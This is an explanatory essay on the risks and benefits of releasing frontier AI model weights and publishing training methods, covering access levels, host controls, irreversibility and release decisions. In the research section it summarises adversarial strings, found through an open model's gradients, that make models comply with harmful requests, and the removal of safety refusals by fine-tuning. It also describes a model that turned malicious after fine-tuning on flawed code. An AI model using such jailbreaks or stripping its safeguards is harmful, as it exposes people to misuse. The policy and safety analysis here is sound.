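# Releasing Frontier AI Weights and Publishing Algorithmic Insights: Misuse, Racing and Irreversibility

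## What is released, and what control goes with it

Frontier AI models are the most capable that exist at a given time, and the companies that train them differ in how much they release. Some keep the model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the trained model as a file that anyone may download. Each company also decides separately whether to publish the methods it used. The dispute over openness is largely about what a person with the file can do that a customer cannot.

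A language model's software splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds those lists with a very large set of other numbers, called weights or parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs enormous quantities of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. When training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned. The code that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, and much of it is free. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, notes that anyone who can get the weights has the model, without the resources needed to develop it.

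Someone who has a large model's weights still needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at a little over four bits each. For the model to answer at a useful speed, nearly all of that has to be in the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. K3's design reduces computation but not memory. Most of the weights belong to 896 sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for any one token, so 104 billion weights are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The next token may need different experts, though, so all of them have to be ready. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory to hold the file.

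So K3 will not run on a home computer, but a university, a mid-sized company or anyone willing to rent the machines by the hour could run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the cost of serving and modifying the largest open models concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. Smaller models need much less computing power but are less capable. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model on a widely used benchmark index, while the best open model of any size scored three points below it.

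### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but this usually overstates what has been released. Programmers build an ordinary program from its source code, so anyone who has that code can read how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Weights are more like the finished program. Someone who downloads them can run and alter the model, but cannot read off what data went into it or repeat the training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to the label "open source" for this reason in *Beyond the Binary*.

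The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the training code and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled outsider to build an equivalent system. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included this description of the data. The standard is demanding but can be met. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

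Open-source and open-weight releases also differ in their licences. An open-source licence may not restrict who uses the software or for what purpose, whereas many developers of open-weight models write their own terms. CSET excludes Meta's Llama 2 from the open-source category for this reason, and Moonshot released K3 under its own "Kimi K3 License". Such terms deter people who worry about being sued, but they may not deter others. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. They consider the ability to download the weights a more pressing governance concern than the licence terms, which seems right for misuse.

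### Degrees of access

There are several arrangements between a secret model and a fully open one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places them on a scale that begins with a system only the developer's own staff can use. The most familiar form of public access is hosted chat, where the user types into a web page or an app and the developer chooses the model version and its standing instructions.

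A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer can write the instructions, send thousands of requests an hour and build a product with it, while the weights stay on the host's machines. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to add abilities or change its behaviour. The customer uploads examples, which the host can review and reject before training a private copy of the model on them. The host then runs that copy for the customer, who never holds its weights.

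Structured access gives selected users deeper access to a model under conditions, again without publishing the weights. For instance, researchers might be allowed to examine a model's internal workings, or a vetted group might get a model that the public does not. Anthropic did the latter in 2026 with its Mythos model, which it offered through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Zhang cites Mythos as a case of a company withholding a model from general release because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

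The next step is to make the weights downloadable, and the step after that is to release the training data and code with them. Outsiders can then study what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, train it again. This last step greatly helps research into how models come to behave as they do, but it changes little about control, which the developer already gave up by making the weights downloadable. Zhang draws the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

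### What a host controls

A developer that serves its own model can limit harm in several ways. Zhang lists updating the safety filters, monitoring patterns of use, revoking access and shutting the system down. Tse and colleagues add giving every user a fix at once and marking the model's output as machine-made. Their account of what a release gives up is especially notable because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself.

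| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can examine prompts and replies for signs of abuse | Ends: the developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and replies | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have any |
| Trained refusals | Users may find wordings that get round them, but cannot alter the model | They come with the file, and further training can remove them |
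| Bans and identity checks | The host can close an account or ask who is behind it | End |
| Say over fine-tuning | The host can offer none, or screen the examples | Ends |
| Updates | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches those who choose to install it |
| Marking of output | The host can add a watermark or a label | Anyone can run the model without it |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | Impossible once copies exist |

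K3 moved from the middle column to the last within two weeks. Moonshot put the model on its own website and API in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip and AI industries, gives that day as the release date. Before then, Moonshot could have cut off any customer or taken the model down. Afterwards, it could still do so on its own service, but anyone it turned away could get the same model elsewhere.

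Most people who use a very large open-weight model will pay a company to host it rather than run it themselves, and that company will have every power in the middle column over its customers. This reduces the contrast between open and closed models a little, but a user banned by one host can move to a less strict one, or rent machines and run the model without oversight from a host. Closed developers also don't always use their powers well. Tse and colleagues observe that even a provider with a controlled service has a limited view of what its customers go on to do. Every power in the middle column also depends on the host protecting the weights from theft.

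### Publishing methods

An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes AI more capable, or cheaper to train or run, rather than a trained model itself. A developer can publish the insight and keep the weights. In 2022, DeepMind published its finding that the large models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size, but it did not release the weights of Chinchilla, the model behind the finding. Competitors could use the finding without having access to the model. A developer can also release the weights without disclosing everything about how it trained the model. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it described the architecture but withheld the training data and training code.

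The two cannot be separated completely. Nobody can run a set of weights without knowing the architecture, meaning the order and kind of the calculations, so a developer that releases weights discloses at least that much. How it chose and cleaned the data, and how it ran the training, can stay secret. With K3 Moonshot disclosed a good deal more than it had to. It named the design changes, promised a technical report on the architecture and training, and put the combined gain from these changes and better training recipes at about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. (Scaling efficiency here means, roughly, how much ability a given amount of computing buys.)

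The weights and the report are useful to different people. A hospital or a hacker wants the weights, which work as soon as somebody loads them. The report is most useful to another laboratory, which needs its own computing power to turn the ideas into a model but may then build one better than K3.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over releasing weights began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that is tiny by current standards. OpenAI declined to publish the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest version immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This became the pattern for staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems between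 them. The delay held back less than it might seem, because OpenAI had described its method, and by August two researchers at Brown University had trained and released a copy of about the same size as the full model.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API. In February 2023, Meta instead offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly. Meta released Llama 2 that July, and almost anyone could download it for free under Meta's licence. Llama became a common base for other developers' models in both the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories first built their models on it.

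In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the weights of R1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. R1's ability and low development cost startled investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. According to Stanford HAI, the release also influenced other Chinese firms, including Baidu, which had followed a closed strategy until then but began to release the weights of some of its leading models.

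K3 came even closer to the frontier. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the difference was slight on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Moonshot reported scores of 88.3 for K3, 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for Sol.

Parts of the Trump administration had already tried to bring in de facto bans on foreign open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and the release of K3 revived the effort. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a rule against US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, including an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, the administration turned to making American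 models more competitive. By then, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports, officials had begun defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, meaning that it trained its own model on their outputs. The White House's AI framework, published around the start of August, left out open models. As of mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported no blacklisting of a Chinese developer over distillation.

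Moonshot still leads in open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common scale on 3 December 2026 and ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released a month earlier, first among them with 337 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's two-day-old Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5.2, which is closed, scored 368, and Raschka puts K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed frontier. The Chinese lead may be harder to maintain. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that limits on advanced chips and new defences against distillation could push Moonshot's Kimi K4 and Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

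The decision to release the next such model raises the same three questions, whoever makes it. How much does the release add to what people could already do with existing models and tools? How does it affect competition between developers and between the countries they work in? And what can anybody do if the release turns out to have been a mistake, given that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out?

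## The arguments for openness

On 24 July, after Kimi K3's arrival, 25 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). They argue that open weights let more organisations use and adapt advanced AI, keep prices down through competition, and give customers control of their own data and models. They also think AI will be safer if many people can examine it. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to deal with unlawful distillation through narrow legal remedies. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

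They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case and that defenders need comparable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes this.

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. The later copy on Microsoft's website lists more than 270, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

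Many of the signatories stand to profit. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that companies selling chips gain from any increase in the number of models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models that only they can serve. Tom's Hardware observed that every model developer among the first 25 signatories already published weights. Nvidia's stake grew in September, when it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, another original signatory, which runs a site where developers share more than three million models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would keep serving every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain by profit, but signing required little of them, because the letter commits nobody to release anything.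 Anthropic's refusal to sign also suits its business. Money therefore explains a good deal about who signed, but the arguments could still be sound.

### Concentration of power

The most ambitious argument is political, and it runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI gains economic and political power from it.
2. If all such models stay closed, a handful of companies will have that control, along with any government that can give them orders.
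3. Power in so few hands is dangerous. Its holders may abuse it, and one breach or bad decision harms everybody who depends on them.
4. Publishing a model's weights gives many other people a copy that works without the developer.

Therefore publishing weights makes the world safer in this respect.

There is some evidence that control is already concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US businesses use through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, one of the first signatories. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, so the two figures probably describe different parts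 of the market. Neither is much evidence about political power. The danger in the third premise lies mostly in the future, when models can do far more of the work that governments and companies now need people for.

The main objection is that weights are only one source of power, and releasing them doesn't redistribute computing capacity, which is scarcer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what held them back with open models, the most common answer was the cost of infrastructure. A university can rent enough machines to run K3, but a company with a hundred thousand accelerators can run thousands of copies at once. If AI systems come to do much of the world's work, the number of copies an organisation can run will matter about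 as much as how good each one is. The weights also don't give their new owner the means to train the next model, so people who rely on open weights depend on somebody with a large computing budget continuing to publish.

Licences can narrow the spread further. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, notes that K3's licence requires a separate agreement from hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold. These companies are best able to offer K3 widely to people who cannot run it themselves.

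The computing objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. A developer with the only good model can set its price, decide who may use it and choose which questions it will answer, and it loses much of that power once people can download a rival. Openness does less to check governments, because open models elsewhere would not remove the advantage of a state that secretly had a better one. Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian state with a more powerful model than anyone else's, and he calls it irrelevant whether such models have open weights, since the most dangerous one may be trained in secret for the army and the security services.

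*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that releasing some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding others might concentrate a great deal of power. A single model could pose both risks, and the most capable models are the most likely to do so.

### Research and audit

The second argument is that publishing weights leads to safety research that would not otherwise happen. Some important questions about a model's safety can be answered only by examining or altering its internals, and an ordinary API returns little besides text. The developer's own staff can do this work, but they are few and their employer has a stake in what they find.

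The premise about looking inside a model is well supported. Someone with the weights can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. They can also calculate gradients, which show how the output would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that don't normally show in its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) concludes that these methods let auditors run stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly than they could by only asking it questions.

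In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the gradients of Vicuna, an open-weight model, to search for strings of characters that would make it comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights they did not have. This gave developers of closed models early warning of a weakness, but it also shows that research on open models can produce attacks on closed ones.

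Outside researchers can discover unexpected behaviour in a model through an API, but they need its weights to look for an explanation inside the model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on code with concealed security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They repeated the experiment on open models, but did not need GPT-4o's weights to make the discovery. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used the weights of a Qwen model from Alibaba to find a pattern in its activations that accompanied the bad behaviour. Removing the pattern removed most of the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers could investigate GPT-4o in a similar way, but outsiders could not.

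Structured access would recover only some of the advantages of openness, according to an early proposal for it, *Structured access* (2022). The paper suggested that an outside researcher could upload an interpretability tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. The developer would also vet any changes to the model, and would have to build and pay for the system.

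Engineering is no longer the main obstacle to giving outside researchers deep access to a model without releasing its weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a service on which many researchers share one running copy of a large open-weight model. They write programs that read or change its activations remotely, so they don't need the weights or the hardware to run them. A closed developer could offer the same service. It would have to guard against people copying the model piece by piece, but Bucknall and colleagues think auditors could have deep access with minimal security risk.

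Developers have been slow to offer outside researchers deeper access to their models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that access through existing APIs was not deep or flexible enough for much research and evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the levels of access evaluators could have. At the lowest level, they can only ask the model questions. Higher levels include seeing the probabilities behind each word and fine-tuning the model without safety filters, and the highest gives complete access to its internals.

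Even a developer that grants access generously has to choose who gets it. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that selecting people by expertise may overlook contributions nobody foresaw. The developer can also turn down a critic, or retire a model before anyone has repeated an experiment on it. A student who has downloaded the model needs nobody's permission to study it and can run the same test again in five years.

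Structured access is therefore a good substitute for open weights in audits, but a poorer one in exploratory research. An audit concerns a particular model, so the weights of K3 don't help someone auditing Claude, and Anthropic can give a few trusted auditors the access they need without giving it to everyone. Exploratory research benefits from large numbers of people trying odd ideas, but most of it can use models well below the frontier. Lambert's list of open models important to research includes Pythia, a family of small models that the non-profit EleutherAI released with the training data and code.

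### Independence

An organisation that builds its work around a closed model can suddenly lose access to it. The developer may raise the price, retire the model or close the organisation's account, whether by choice or because a government orders it to. Nobody can do this to a copy of the model on the organisation's own machines. On this argument, organisations should be able to download any model they will depend on.

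The risk became less hypothetical on 12 June 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, because it saw no other way to comply.

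According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then relaxed the controls on 30 June, and that Fable was back worldwide by the next day. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

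If Fable had been an open-weight model, a company in Paris or São Paulo with its own copy would have been unaffected. But the episode also suggests that most customers could manage with a less capable open-weight model. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors' models kept working throughout. Customers lost the best model for nearly three weeks and used a slightly worse one instead. A downloaded model of moderate ability would have given them the same protection, even if every American company had gone offline at once.

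A harder problem for the argument is that switching a model off can also be a safety measure. Anthropic thought this order was a mistake, but it said in the same statement that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. No order, justified or not, can switch off a copy that a hospital or a ransomware gang has already downloaded. The argument is therefore convincing for models that nobody would ever have good reason to withdraw, but much less so for others.

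Open weights may also bring less independence than their users expect. Lambert notes that the licences for the first three generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight models, allowed Google to restrict use remotely, although Gemma 4 has an ordinary open-source licence.

### Competition, cost, privacy and language

The everyday arguments for openness have better evidence than the more dramatic ones. When anyone may host a model, hosts compete on price, and the model limits what closed developers can charge. According to Mozilla's figures for September 2026, the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored almost as well. Amodei himself accepts that open weights expand access, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control.

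The price of a model is only part of the cost of using it, however. In Mozilla's survey, more developers used open models than closed ones (79% against 71%), but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes the gap to deployment tools rather than the models. It is also unclear who will keep paying for training. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors don't like a product that is free, and he wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying such models. Without a subsidy, the supply of open models may depend on companies that make their money elsewhere and could stop releasing them.

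Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, since no prompts leave the building. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident planning a protest who cannot safely use ChatGPT or Claude, because a government may ask the company for records or spies may steal them. Gladstein has worked with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI. Many people in countries where dissidents face these risks also lack a credit card to subscribe with.

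His case is strong for a model on the dissident's own laptop, but he admits that phone-sized models are too weak to run the personal assistants that activists need. A frontier model does not solve this, because she would have to rent a server to run it, and her plans would again be on somebody else's computer. Better small models would help her much more than the release of a bigger one.

Mozilla describes two projects that serve people whom large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs offline on a phone. Both projects rely on small, specialised models, and the broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, which is closer to local ownership than to unrestricted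 release.

### Which benefits need frontier weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists many of these benefits. It states that they may outweigh the added risk of release for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this passage in their framework for frontier open-weight models but omit the restriction to such models, so the passage appears to support releasing models it does not cover. Amodei takes nearly the same position as the report, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The dispute is mostly about models with dangerous capabilities, so it helps to know which benefits would remain if developers released only models about a year behind the frontier.

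| Benefit | What a model a year behind would give | What frontier weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and offline use | Most of it, since personal devices can run only smaller models anyway | Something for organisations that own large servers |
| Local languages and specialised tasks | Most of it, through fine-tuning | A better starting point, sooner |
| Exploratory research | A great deal | The chance to study behaviour that only the most capable models show |
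| Audit of a frontier model | Almost nothing | Full access for anyone, where structured access would serve a chosen few |
| Protection from being cut off | A usable fallback | A fallback with little loss of quality |
| Lower prices | Cheap routine work | Pressure on the price of the best models |
| Limits on concentrated power | Some protection against total dependence | Most of the benefit, for those with enough computing |

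The letter's argument about cost fits mostly in the middle column. Its signatories recommend keeping frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

A model that is a year behind is much less capable, though. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla calculates from METR's data that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which is a factor of about 4.5 over a year. When the best closed model can manage a nine-hour task, a model a year behind can manage one of about two hours. At the 3.9-month doubling time Mozilla finds for open models, the factor is more than eight. This gap hardly matters for translating a leaflet or sorting a clinic's records, but it matters a great deal for a company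 trying to compete with a frontier developer or a country trying not to depend on one. The argument from power therefore depends on the release of frontier weights more than the other arguments do, and those are the weights whose release could do the most harm.

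## Why a release cannot be undone, and what follows

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) builds this asymmetry into an economic model of why companies give AI models away. Each firm either opens its AI model permanently or keeps it closed for one more period, with the option of opening it later.

Because of this asymmetry, a developer should want better evidence before publishing a model's weights than before putting the same model on a website. How much better depends on what the developer gives up by publishing. Release can still be the right decision, since many sensible decisions are permanent.

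### Recall, repair and knowledge of use

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model, fix every copy, or see what people do with it. Makers of most other products keep at least one of these abilities. A phone maker, for example, can't collect the phones it has sold, but it can send them updates and learn from crash reports what is going wrong.

People also modify the copies that make recall impossible. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how people fine-tune a released model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines or connect it to tools, then upload the result for others to modify again. A developer that wanted to undo a release would have to find all these variants, many under other names. Its safety tests would be poor evidence of how the variants behave, because it ran those tests on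 the original model.

The ability to repair a model is harder to lose completely, since the developer can always publish a corrected version. Tse and colleagues point out that a few open models underlie a large share of applications, so one fault can cause failures in many places until each downstream developer installs the fix. A hospital whose model gives wrong doses will want the correction, but somebody using a model to write ransomware has no reason to install an update that prevents this.

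It is easy to underrate how much knowledge of a model's use a developer loses by releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues list some partial substitutes: developers can study abuse of similar hosted models, monitor modified versions that people share publicly, and exchange incident reports. None of these shows what someone does with the model on a private machine. A developer may therefore never learn that a release was a mistake, and a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

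### The value of waiting

The standard economic treatment of irreversible decisions comes from conservation. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, traces it to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They asked whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Preserving it has an extra value because the authorities can still allow logging later, whereas they can't bring back a logged forest. Keeping a model's weights closed similarly leaves the developer free to release them later.

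The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the conditions under which this extra value exists. The outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and delaying must make it possible to learn more about the outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks its model is 90% likely to be safe. Releasing it brings benefits worth 8 if it is safe and does harm worth 50 if it isn't. The expected value of releasing now (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2. If the developer had to choose between releasing now and never releasing, it should therefore release now.

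But suppose the developer can first run a test that reveals whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit by 2. The developer then releases the model if it is safe, gaining 6, and keeps it closed if it is dangerous, losing nothing.

| Choice | Model safe (90%) | Model dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 | −50 | 2.2 |
| Wait, at a cost of 2 | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
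| Wait, at a cost of 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

Waiting is worth 3.2 more than releasing at once, but this advantage depends on the release being permanent. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the harm to 5, releasing now would be worth 6.7, and it would be better to release the model and find out whether it is dangerous. Companies treat most software this way, which is usually reasonable when they can patch it.

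The argument no longer holds in the last row, where the loss from delay is 6 and the developer does better to release untested. The two choices break even at a loss of about 5.6. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where "wait and learn" is sensible only if little is lost by waiting.

A developer can reduce the drawbacks of delaying a weight release by hosting the model in the meantime. Most customers can then use it, while the developer keeps the controls that come with hosting. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did roughly this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But hosting doesn't help people who need to use the model offline or out of a foreign company's reach, so they still have to wait for the weights.

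The perfect test is the least realistic part of the example. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Suppose the test never flags a safe model as dangerous but catches only half of the dangerous ones. If delay loses 2, waiting is now worth 2.9, only slightly more than releasing at once. If the test caught fewer than 36% of dangerous models, waiting would be the worse choice. The argument therefore supports a delay used to learn about the model's safety, but not an open-ended delay with no plan for testing.

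### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may have models of similar ability, and any one of them can make that ability available to everyone by releasing its model's weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations of this kind, in which any member of a group can take an action that affects them all. One of its examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

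The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or reckless. In the model, everybody wants the common good, estimates the value of acting, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose a release has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer wrongly releases when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If five developers judge independently, the probability that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one releases 58% of the time. With ten developers, the figure is 82%.

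The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and in a larger group that developer is likely to have overestimated the value of release by more. The opposite mistake, in which all five hold back a beneficial release, would happen only about once in 10,000 cases if the true value were +1. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when others can undo the action, but the four developers that held back can't undo the fifth one's release.

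They suggest that developers pool their evidence, require a higher estimate of a release's value before acting alone, or defer to a group decision. In the example, a majority vote among the five would approve the harmful release only about 3% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because the most pessimistic developer would then decide. In 58% of cases, the group would block a release worth +1. National law is only a partial remedy. Each country may settle the matter among its own developers, but the country with the most favourable view of release can still allow it for the whole world.

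*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a thoughtful person wouldn't just follow their own estimate. One person's decision to publish matters only if everyone else has held back, and if they have, they probably know something that person doesn't. In the post's example, each of 15 people considering whether to publish a risky paper judges its value correctly 75% of the time. Those who judge it favourably should then publish only about 15% of the time. The post's formulas imply that a harmful paper is still published in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgement. A majority vote would approve it less than 2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss reasoning from other people's restraint, but doubt that people can usually do it.

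The model's assumptions fit AI developers only loosely. Developers run similar tests and read each other's safety reports, so they will often make the same mistakes, which makes the number of developers matter less. They also have commercial motives. Habibi found that a ten-point lead over the best open model on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that a developer would open its own model. The company that releases may therefore be the one with the smallest lead to protect, whatever it believes about safety. The 58% is not a forecast, but the chance of a mistaken release probably still rises with the number of developers able to make one.

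Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society usually copes. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little damage, because the drug goes through years of trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Open-weight release has some of the features that worry him, since a mistaken developer can make a model available worldwide before outsiders have tested it.

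### Obsolescence, delisting, theft and entrenched power

Although nobody can recall a released model, people move on to better ones. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If a mistaken release matters only until the next good model arrives, its permanence does little harm.

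This objection is reasonable for harms that depend on being ahead. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used better models to find and fix the same flaws. But the objection fails for harms that depend on reaching a fixed level of ability. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, it will still be able to in five years, and the main hope is to block some other step, such as by screening DNA orders. Even where the objection holds, the copies remain, and they become less important largely because a newer public model can do the same things and more.

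Obsolescence does increase the loss from waiting. Suppose the benefit of 8 in the earlier example is spread evenly over a useful life of twelve months. A three-month test then forfeits 2 of that benefit, and a nine-month test forfeits 6. With those odds, a test that took much more than eight months would be worse than no test, so developers that want to test before releasing need to do it quickly.

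Delisting is a partial substitute for recall. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. Most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest models, so a refusal by the main hosts would put such a model out of reach for many of them. But the hosts can't delete private copies, and Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions. Delisting can slow a model's further spread, but it has little effect on people who already have both the file and the hardware to run it, including some of those most able to do harm.

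Closed weights can escape too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists theft, leaks and distillation among the ways a determined adversary might get round a closed model, along with buying access through intermediaries or using a rival's release. In its baseline, which uses assumed rates, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, while scattered defenders such as independent software maintainers take 1.43. On those figures, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute within a year, so withholding delays the defenders more.

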